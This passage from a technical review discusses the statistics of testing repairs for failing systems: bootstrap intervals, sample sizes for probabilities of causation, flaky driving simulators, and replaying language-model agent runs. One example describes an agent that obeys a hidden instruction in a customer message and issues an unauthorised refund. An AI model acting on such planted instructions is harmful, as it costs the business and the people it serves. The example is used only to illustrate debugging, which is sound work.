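Repairs of the same failure may also resemble each other. DeCaF keeps up to seven per failure, all close to the same input. A tester can account for this without estimating ρ by resampling whole failing tests, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. From the N failing tests that have scores, draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
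2. For each test drawn, include all its repairs and all their variants.
3. Calculate the overall score.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Suppose ten failing tests have one repair each. Nine repairs pass all 50 variants and one passes none, so the score is 0.90. Treating the 500 runs as independent gives an interval of about 0.87 to 0.92. Resampling the failing tests gives 0.70 to 1.00, because the test with the bad repair is sometimes drawn three times and sometimes not at all.

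To compare two methods, the tester should use the same failing tests for both in each random draw and calculate the difference in their scores, so that both methods face the same mix of easy and hard failures. The tester also needs a rule for failures that a method did not repair, such as counting them as zero or using only failures that both methods repaired.

Resampling can't show how uncertain a score is when every repair scores 1, because every new sample then also scores 1. Random search with a random forest has a sufficiency of 1.00 for the cruise control, where it repaired about 25 failures. A tester can instead treat each failure as one observation. If all 25 had perfect repairs, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower confidence bound of 0.86 for the share of such failures with perfect repairs.

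Failing tests may not be independent either. DeCaF ran 50 searches for each chasing-cars requirement, all minimizing robustness, so several may have ended in the same part of the input space. To estimate how a method would do on new requirements, a tester should resample the 13 requirements instead. There are only three systems, which is too few to give a useful interval for new ones.

### Choosing a repair and scoring it on the same runs

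An engineer with seven repairs for one failure will probably want the one with the highest sufficiency score. Suppose all seven have a true pass rate of 0.90 and each runs in 50 random contexts. The best score among the seven will average 0.95, which exceeds the true rate only by chance. With 100 repairs, the best score would average 0.99.

The simplest remedy is to choose the repair with one set of runs and score it with another. If new runs are impractical, the tester can divide the 5% error probability by seven, which widens the intervals enough that all seven are likely to be correct at once. If the best repair passed all 50 runs, the lower limit of its interval falls from 0.93 to 0.89.

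Ghazal and colleagues select repairs for closeness and variety, then measure sufficiency, so this bias should not affect their scores for individual repairs. It could slightly favour the configuration they recommend, because they chose it after seeing the results for all six.

Stopping when the results look favourable causes a similar error. A tester might run 50 variants, find the interval too wide or the score too low, add 50 more and look again. Each interval is valid only if the number of runs was fixed in advance. With five equally spaced looks, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value rises to about 14%. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in most of the earlier work they reviewed on systems with unknown transition probabilities, and compared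 it to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right".

A tester can split the error probability among the looks, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. This keeps the total from exceeding 5% but makes the intervals wider than necessary. Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to be correct at every number of runs simultaneously, so the tester can stop at any time. In their experiments, a tool built on these sequences needed on average one fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method. Part of that saving came from other improvements, and it was measured on their models, so sufficiency tests may gain less.

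### Runs needed for the probabilities of causation

Estimating how often a change helps takes more runs than estimating a pass rate. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of contexts that pass with the change and fail without it. A tester who has only the separate pass rates with and without the change can only put bounds on PNS, and each bound has its own sampling error.

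Li, Mao and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Adequate Size of Experimental and Observational Samples*, calculated how many samples are needed for a margin of error of 0.05 at 95% confidence. A single probability needs 385, and a difference between two needs 1,537. The full bounds also use observational data, in which people chose for themselves, and need 6,147 samples of each kind, experimental and observational. This last figure is high because the calculation adds the margins of four estimated probabilities, allowing for all four to be off by their full margin in the worst direction.

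Independent errors partly cancel, so Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, add variances instead. With m experimental samples, half of them with the change, and n observational samples, the margin is at most

1.96 √(1/m + 1/(4n)).

If m = n and the margin is 0.05, 1,921 samples of each kind are required, about 31% of the earlier figure. A tester with a simulator but no recorded data can compute the lower bound from just the difference between two pass rates. By the same reasoning, this takes 769 runs with the change and 769 without it.

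Cheng and colleagues also suggest that 500 samples can work well in practice, because the average error in their simulations fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300. This evidence is weaker than it seems because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average error as they define it, so it can be small even when individual estimates vary widely. They describe the variance with 481 samples as relatively large.

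None of these figures is enough to estimate the probability of sufficiency (PS), the share of failing contexts that the change would fix. Estimating PS involves dividing the difference between the pass rates with and without the change by the failure rate without it. If 90% of contexts pass without the change, an error of 0.05 in that difference becomes an error of about 0.5 in PS.

In a deterministic simulator, the tester can estimate PS directly by running contexts without the change until enough fail, then rerunning only the failures with the change. About 385 failing contexts give a margin of error of 0.05. If 10% of contexts fail, finding them takes about 3,850 runs, and the reruns bring the total to about 4,235. The 50 runs of a typical sufficiency test would include about five failing contexts, far too few to estimate PS.

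### What to report with a score

Readers need to know which failures and repairs necessity and sufficiency scores cover to interpret them. The table gives this information for nearest-neighbour search with M5 on the chasing cars.

| Information | What Ghazal and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Failures attempted and repaired | 177 attempted, 59% repaired |
| Number of repairs scored | up to seven per failure, total missing |
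| Necessity score | 0.13 |
| What the tester undid, and how many reversals had to fail | one input variable at a time, with an ambiguous rule for combining the results |
| Share of repairs that change only one signal | missing |
| Sufficiency score | 0.88, from 50 variants per repair |
| Source of the contexts | random values from the full permitted ranges |
| Number of inputs left to vary | missing |
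| Base pass rate in the same contexts | missing |
| Scores on failures that all methods repaired | missing |
| Interval based on resampling failing tests | missing |

Most of the missing entries could be filled in from a record of which inputs each repair changed and how each run ended, without new simulations. Estimating the base pass rate would take one extra batch of random runs per requirement. The software is publicly available as the package *DeCaF* (2025), so other researchers could rerun the evaluation and supply the missing entries.

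## Systems that do not repeat themselves

The tests of necessity and sufficiency are simplest when a system always gives the same result for the same inputs, but many systems do not. Suppose a failing run passes 16% of the time when a tester repeats it with identical inputs. If the tester makes a change that has no effect and runs the system again, the system will still pass 16% of the time, and the change will then look like a valid repair. In those cases, the system will fail again 84% of the time when the tester undoes the change, because that is how often these inputs fail, and the change will also look necessary.

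When a system can behave differently on the same inputs, a single run is weak evidence, so both tests compare pass rates over repeated runs. A repair is valid to the extent that it raises the pass rate, and a change within it is necessary to the extent that undoing that change lowers the rate. The reversal test also becomes informative for repairs with only one change, because undoing the change restores the inputs of the failing run, but the system may still pass.

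Sufficiency was already a rate across contexts, but when a system doesn't repeat itself, the rate also reflects variation between runs in the same context. A score of 0.8 can mean that the repair always works in 80% of contexts and never in the rest, or that it works 80% of the time in every context. In the first case, the engineer can look for another condition the repair needs, such as a dry road, but in the second there is no such condition to find. The engineer can tell the two cases apart by running a few contexts several times each.

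### Flaky driving simulators

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing about it has changed. Measured rates for driving simulators range from almost none to most tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky and excludes them from its dataset. According to Valle and colleagues, the share of flaky tests in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reached 68% under one definition of flakiness and 74% under another in the worst-affected setups.

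In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 scenarios in CARLA, a detailed simulator built on a game engine, and 1,000 in the simpler MetaDrive, repeating each scenario ten times. They found 96 flaky scenarios in CARLA (43.6%) and 3 in MetaDrive (0.3%). They count a scenario as flaky if the number of violations differs between runs, so a scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others is flaky even though it always fails. The share of CARLA scenarios that switch between pass and fail may therefore be lower than 43.6%. The two simulators also ran different driving software on different scenarios, so the difference in flakiness may not come from the simulators alone.

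In one CARLA scenario, a car from the next lane cuts in on the tested car. In some runs the other car accelerates ahead first, and a severe crash ends the run. In others it is still behind when it changes lanes, and the tested car recovers from a milder collision and finishes the route. A tester who removed an irrelevant obstacle between two such runs could easily conclude that removing it led to the better outcome.

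In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, repeated runs diverged within the first three observations, which suggests that most of the variation starts when the simulator sets up the scene. Osikowicz and colleagues expect fixing this would make many more scenarios repeatable. They suspect that rounding errors and parallel tasks with no fixed order also contribute to the variation.

Yaacov and colleagues used MetaDrive for their necessary explanations and assumed that the same inputs always give the same trajectory. A rate of 3 in 1,000 suggests that this assumption is nearly right. But their scenes contained 15 to 19 obstacles, which may leave less room for small deviations than ordinary traffic does.

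Variation can also come from sources other than the simulator. Valle and colleagues studied an elevator controller that uses a randomised search to assign elevators, a mobile robot whose simulator and messaging software behave differently from run to run, and a robot arm whose neural network turns random noise into movements. When they shrank failing tests for these systems, the smaller tests often failed more consistently than the originals. Valle and colleagues think shrinking removes parts of a run that add variation without contributing to the failure. A tester can therefore shrink a failing run before testing repairs. If the shrunken run fails nearly every time, a useless repair is unlikely to pass by chance.

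### Net gain

Language-model agents vary even more. At each step of a task, the model reads the history so far and chooses an action, such as a web search or a message to another agent, and the result becomes part of the history. The model usually picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. But Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that the output of models on a provider's servers varies even at temperature zero, because of rounding and the way the provider groups requests.

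Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often multi-agent systems fail at web tasks they have already completed. They repeated each of 54 successful runs three times at temperature zero. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

A repair for an agent usually replaces one step of the recorded run, and the agent continues from there. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, measure such a repair by its *net gain*:

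net gain = p(h, a′) − p(h, a)

Here h is the history before the step, a is the original action, a′ is its replacement, and p is the probability that the agent succeeds if it takes the given action and then finishes the task itself. If 5 of 10 continuations succeed after the replacement and 3 of 10 succeed after the original action, the estimated net gain is 0.2. Liao and Liang subtract the original action's success probability because that action can also succeed on a re-run, and a repair should get credit only for the success it adds.

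When a repair makes only one change, net gain combines the validity check and the reversal test, because its second term is the success rate after undoing that change. Because net gain is a difference between two pass rates, it can be zero when the repair helps and harms equally often.

A plain re-run gives a different baseline, because the agent may choose another action at the same step. Suppose an agent picked a bad search term, which always leads to failure, but would pick a good one, which always leads to success, in 80% of draws. Forcing the good term has a net gain of 1, which shows that the choice of term mattered in this run. Letting the agent choose again succeeds 80% of the time, so forcing the good term raises the success rate by only 0.2 compared with trying again. The sufficiency test involves the same choice of baseline, between failing values and random ones.

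### What plain re-running achieves

Dubey (2026) measured a re-run baseline in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. Simple programs checked each agent's final answer, for example by recalculating a total from the figures the agent had received. Dubey took 55 wrong runs that these checks had flagged, returned each to its last fact-gathering step, and let the agent continue with or without an added instruction. The table shows averages over three repeats.

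| Added instruction | Failures recovered | Gain over plain re-run |
|---|---|---|
| none (plain re-run) | 16% | |
| which check failed | 45% | 29 points |
| a general request to check again | 36% | 20 points |
| what the check found, with figures | 36% | 20 points |
| use the calculator | 28% | 12 points |

The calculator instruction's advantage over a plain re-run could easily be chance (p = 0.17), though without the first row the instruction would seem to repair more than a quarter of failures. The advantage of an adaptive method that recovered 21% could easily be chance too. After a correction for testing five methods, only the instruction naming the failed check is clearly better than a plain re-run. Supplying the figures did not help further, although 26 of the 55 messages with figures contained the correct total. This suggests that the improvement does not come from giving the agent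 the answer.

The baseline can be much lower for harder tasks. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failures from three agent frameworks and re-ran each up to three times; 6.9% succeeded at least once. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer repaired 4.3%, and adding a critic repaired 3.7%, so the feedback did no better than another try. Their method looks for suspicious steps, rewinds to one and adds an instruction about the apparent problem. It repaired 20.2% in a single attempt. The same kind of intervention at a random step, without information about the problem, repaired 3.7%, so rewinding alone does not explain the improvement. The experiment does not separate the benefit of finding the right step from the benefit of the instruction.

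Luan and colleagues also found that only 68% of re-runs failed in the same way as the original. Few re-runs succeeded, so most of the rest must have failed differently. As with simulated crashes, the type of failure matters, because a reversal test that records only pass or fail would treat these different failures as the original one coming back and overstate how necessary a change was.

A success can also be misleading. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the pages the agent read did not contain the weather records. In a re-run, the agent gave the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that the answer relied on general historical patterns. The outcome changed from fail to pass, but the agent still had no evidence for its answer.

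### How often a useless repair passes

Systems for debugging agents often accept a repair after very few replays. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which was developed for teams of agents, replays each repair three times and labels the explanation behind it "validated" if at least two replays succeed. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) proposes three replacements for a step and counts the step as a cause of the failure if any one of them leads to success.

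If a useless repair succeeds at the same rate s as a plain re-run, it passes at least two of three independent replays with probability 3s² − 2s³. At Dubey's rate of 16%, this probability is about 7%. A tester who tries ten useless repairs and accepts any that pass at least two of three replays will accept at least one about half the time, if the repairs' results are independent.

| Success rate of a plain re-run | At least one of three replays succeeds | At least two of three succeed | Two of three succeed for at least one of ten repairs |
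|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 16% | 41% | 7% | 51% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% | 91% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 99.9% |

The 7% is a minimum, because 16% is an average over different failures, and any variation between them raises the 7%. For example, if half of the failures never succeed on a re-run and the other half succeed 32% of the time, the two-of-three rule accepts a useless repair 12% of the time.

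A stricter rule would accept fewer useless repairs but reject more useful ones. If a repair had to succeed in six of ten replays, a useless one would pass 0.2% of the time at a 16% baseline, and the chance that at least one of ten useless repairs passed would be about 2%. But a repair that raises the success rate to 45%, as Dubey's best instruction did, would pass only 26% of the time. Estimating the success rates with and without the repair and reporting the difference avoids having to choose between these errors.

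The second column of the table would describe CausalFlow's rule if each proposal led to one ordinary, random continuation of the run. In practice, Bonagiri and colleagues replay runs deterministically where they can, as in a set of programming tasks where they execute the code. In their other three benchmarks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs they report (64%), a model predicts whether the changed run would succeed. These repairs have been predicted to work but not tested by a run, like DeCaF candidates before their final simulation. Two further models criticise each attribution, but this involves no additional runs.

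DoVer's rule is stricter and adds a useful category for inconclusive results. If at least two replays carry out the change but fewer than two succeed and there is little progress, Ma and colleagues count the explanation as refuted. If the agents do not carry out the change, the result is usually inconclusive. In one case, a repair told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one screen. The failure that followed was not evidence against the repair, because the agent never carried it out. After Ma and colleagues gave the agent the missing tool and improved its handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive.

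Neither study reports re-running the agent without the repair from the step that the repair changes. The CausalFlow study assumes that an unrepaired agent has a recovery rate of zero "by definition", although a second attempt can succeed. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that revise the final answer or continue from the end of the run. These methods rescued none of 26 failures, but they did not let the agent start again from an earlier point.

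DoVer's published figures show that some interventions succeeded much more reliably than others. In 99 interventions on harder web research tasks, 17.6% of replays succeeded. If every intervention had that chance of success, the two-of-three rule would have validated about 8% of them, but it validated 16%. In 63 interventions on easier tasks, 27.5% of replays succeeded, and the rule validated 35% rather than the expected 19%. Some of the repairs may have been good, or the agents may usually solve a few of the tasks on a second attempt. Re-running the same steps without the repairs would show which explanation is right.

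The harder tasks averaged four interventions each. With a re-run rate of 16% and four useless repairs per task, the rule would validate at least one repair in about a quarter of tasks.

### Re-drawing one step at a time

Shah's Causal Agent Replay tests explanations by re-running the agent. In one example, a customer message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. An engineer wants to know which step to fix. Issuing the refund is the wrong step to fix, because it only carried out the decision.

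To test step k, the program restores the recorded history before it, including all earlier actions, and lets the agent choose again at step k. This is called re-drawing the step. The agent then finishes the task, and the program repeats the process many times. The effect of the step is the drop in the rate of bad outcomes compared with the recorded run. The method needs no proposed correction, because the agent supplies the alternative actions. A repair of the step has to achieve a higher success rate than re-drawing it does.

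The difficulty is that the agent also makes new choices at every later step. Suppose a run has three steps and the outcome depends only on step 2, which goes wrong half the time. It went wrong in the recorded run.

| Step re-drawn | Later steps that change too | Bad outcomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 3 | none | 100% | 0 |

Step 1 is irrelevant, but re-drawing it gives the agent another chance at step 2, so both steps have the same effect. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which is the last point where a new decision could still make the run succeed. In the example, this is step 2. Shah's program found the right step in a synthetic test of the same form.

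The step that the rule selects can depend on the number of replays. Suppose that re-drawing the decision to refund prevents the refund in 60% of replays, and re-drawing the step that issues the refund prevents it in 5%, because the agent occasionally does not issue it. If re-drawing the issuing step prevents the refund in one of 20 replays, the effect is not significant, so the rule selects the decision. If it does so in ten of 200, the effect is significant and the rule selects the issuing step, even though the agent's behaviour is the same. Requiring a minimum effect, such as 10 percentage points, would prevent this.

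A rule that chooses one step also cannot describe a failure with joint causes. Shah's other synthetic test has a failure that occurs only if two steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent re-draws it. The chance of failure then depends on how many of the two steps keep their recorded, wrong actions:

| Steps kept as recorded | Chance of failure |
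|---|---|
| neither | 0.09 |
| one | 0.30 |
| both | 1.00 |

Re-drawing the earlier step also re-draws the later one, which lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Re-drawing only the later step lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although re-drawing can lower the chance of failure by at most 0.91.

Shah divides the credit with *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. The program starts with every step re-drawn, then fixes the steps at their recorded actions one by one and measures how much each raises the chance of failure. It averages the results over different orders. Here, a step raises the chance by 0.21 if it is fixed before the other relevant step (from 0.09 to 0.30) and by 0.70 if it is fixed after (from 0.30 to 1). The average is 0.455 for each step, and the two values add up to 0.91. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and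 0.45, and almost zero for a third, irrelevant step.

Correcting either step would prevent this failure, but equal Shapley values, like a ranking of messages, do not show whether an engineer has to correct both steps or just one. Li and colleagues determine this by searching for minimal repair families.

Both tests used small artificial models with known answers. They show that the calculations work, but not how well the method finds the cause of a real agent's failure. The effect it measures for a step also includes everything that happens after that step is re-drawn. Shah suggests using common random numbers to isolate a step's direct effect, but notes that it is hard to share them between two runs once their histories differ.

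### Repairs that suit a different agent

The success rate of a repair also depends on what finishes the task. Liao and Liang call this the executor, which includes the model, its prompt, its settings and the rules for handling invalid actions. Developers often test repairs with a stronger model, or with the same model at temperature zero, and then give the chosen repair to the original agent. Liao and Liang measured how much this switch lowers the success rate.

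Their main experiments used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online store. For each agent and environment, they took 60 failures without checking whether any repair would help. They chose three steps in each failed run and collected about six possible replacements per step in ALFWorld and ten or more in WebShop. The agent that had failed then continued ten times from each replacement. They used five of these runs to choose a repair and the other five to score it, so that lucky runs could not both get a repair chosen and raise its score. Another model chose from the same replacements using five runs of its own, and they scored that choice on the original agent's runs too. The loss is the difference in net gain between the two choices.

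| Environment | Agent that runs the repair | Model that chooses it | Loss | Gain from choosing well instead of at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| ALFWorld | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| WebShop | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| WebShop | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| WebShop | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 0.17 | 0.31 |

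The numbers in the model names give the models' sizes in billions of parameters. The ALFWorld figures are success probabilities, and the WebShop figures are rewards between 0 and 1. In ALFWorld, using the larger Qwen model's choices lowered the smaller one's success rate by 25 percentage points, about a third of the gain from careful choice. The WebShop losses were about half of the possible gain, though small in absolute terms. Choosing on the basis of a single run of the original agent at temperature zero lowered success probability by 0.08 to 0.13 in ALFWorld and reward by 0.06 to 0.13 in WebShop.

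One reason is that a stronger model may not need the repair. In one failed run, the 7B model's best repair was going to the fridge at the first step. The 14B model succeeded from that step without help, so the repair had no value for it. But the loss was still 0.17 when Liao and Liang looked only at failures where the 14B model also struggled at the step the 7B model most needed to change.

The two models sometimes need different repairs. In 37 failures, earlier runs had favored a different candidate for each model. In fresh runs, each model did better on average with its own candidate than with the other's, by 0.33 for the 7B model and 0.18 for the 14B model. Adding runs of a model other than the one being repaired therefore improves the choice of repair only slowly. In ALFWorld, choosing with twenty runs of the 14B model per candidate worked about as well as choosing with one run of the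 7B model.

Even a new version of the same agent can be a poor substitute for the old one. After Liao and Liang trained the 7B model further on successful repairs, the new versions lost 0.55 to 0.60 when they chose repairs for the old version. They no longer had trouble at many of the steps where the old version needed help, so their runs were of little use for identifying which repair it needed.

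The study covers small models and repairs of a single step. Its ALFWorld candidates also included the action recommended by a planning program with full knowledge of the environment, and this action was usually the best candidate. Without such candidates, the loss from using the 14B model was still 0.20. Other models found good actions for a given step in ALFWorld, where one action often suited every model, but they were worse at choosing which step to change. So a developer can let a strong model suggest repairs, but should test them with the agent that will carry them out. In ALFWorld, three runs per candidate gave results within 0.02 of those from five runs.

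### Restored states that differ from the original run

Testing a repair in the middle of a run requires restoring the state the agent was in at that point. A program can save a snapshot of the files, databases and messages, load it several times and check that the copies behave alike. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows that copies can behave alike and still differ from the original run.

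Researchers used a test environment for agents in which tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed set of rules so that only the environment could vary. They then loaded a snapshot of each of 24 states into five new processes that started from the original run's seed. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

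The snapshot had left out the run's position in the sequence of random numbers. Suppose the seed produces 0.61, 0.48, 0.03 and 0.77, and a tool fails when its number is below 0.05. By the time of the snapshot, the original run has used two numbers, so its next tool call gets 0.03 and fails. Every restored copy starts again at 0.61, so the same call succeeds. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states at both failure rates.

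To find this error, the tester has to compare an unchanged copy with the original run, or with a run that repeats all the earlier steps. Comparing copies with each other cannot reveal it. Checking the final result is also unreliable, because the rules retried failed tool calls and every run ended with the same result even when its steps differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change the behaviour of a language model, which might respond to a failed call by trying something else.

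Copies with the same seed also cause a problem for acceptance rules. If all the randomness comes from the environment, three replays with one seed will all succeed or all fail. A useless repair with a 16% chance of success would then pass a two-of-three rule 16% of the time instead of 7%.

### Exact replay or repeated sampling

An exact replay keeps the random numbers as well as the state, so it can show whether a particular run would have passed with a change. Repeated sampling draws new random numbers each time and estimates how often the change helps. To measure net gain, the restored runs must have the same probability of each result as the original, but they do not have to match it step by step.

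Exact replay needs only one run with the change and one without it, whereas sampling needs about 40 of each to reliably detect an improvement from 16% to 45%. But the replay result can apply very narrowly. Suppose an agent failed because a tool broke down on its third call. Any edit that adds an earlier call to the tool gives the third random number, which caused the failure, to a different call, and the run may then pass. The edit is a valid repair of that run, but sampling would show a net gain near zero. An engineer who wants to improve the agent should therefore trust the sampled result, though investigating a single accident may still require exact replay.

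The system often determines whether a tester can use exact replay or needs repeated runs. Shah found that a model running locally with a fixed seed and one request at a time replayed exactly, but a provider's servers rarely allow this setup. MetaDrive already replays almost exactly, whereas many CARLA scenarios need repeated runs.

For agents, combining replay with a live run works better than a complete re-run. Luan and colleagues replayed the recorded answers of models and tools up to a chosen step, checking that each request matched the recording, and then let the system run freely. This reproduced the original failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% for complete re-runs. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused only two or three steps, and 26 points when it reused nine or more. Later steps can still change for reasons outside the agent. In one case, Wikipedia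 answered a request in the original run but refused it in the replay because it had received too many.

To test a repair this way, a tester should first check an unchanged replay against the original run. The tester should then run replays with the original action and replays with the new one, using a fresh seed for each replay. Alternating the two kinds over the same period prevents a change in an outside service from looking like an effect of the repair.
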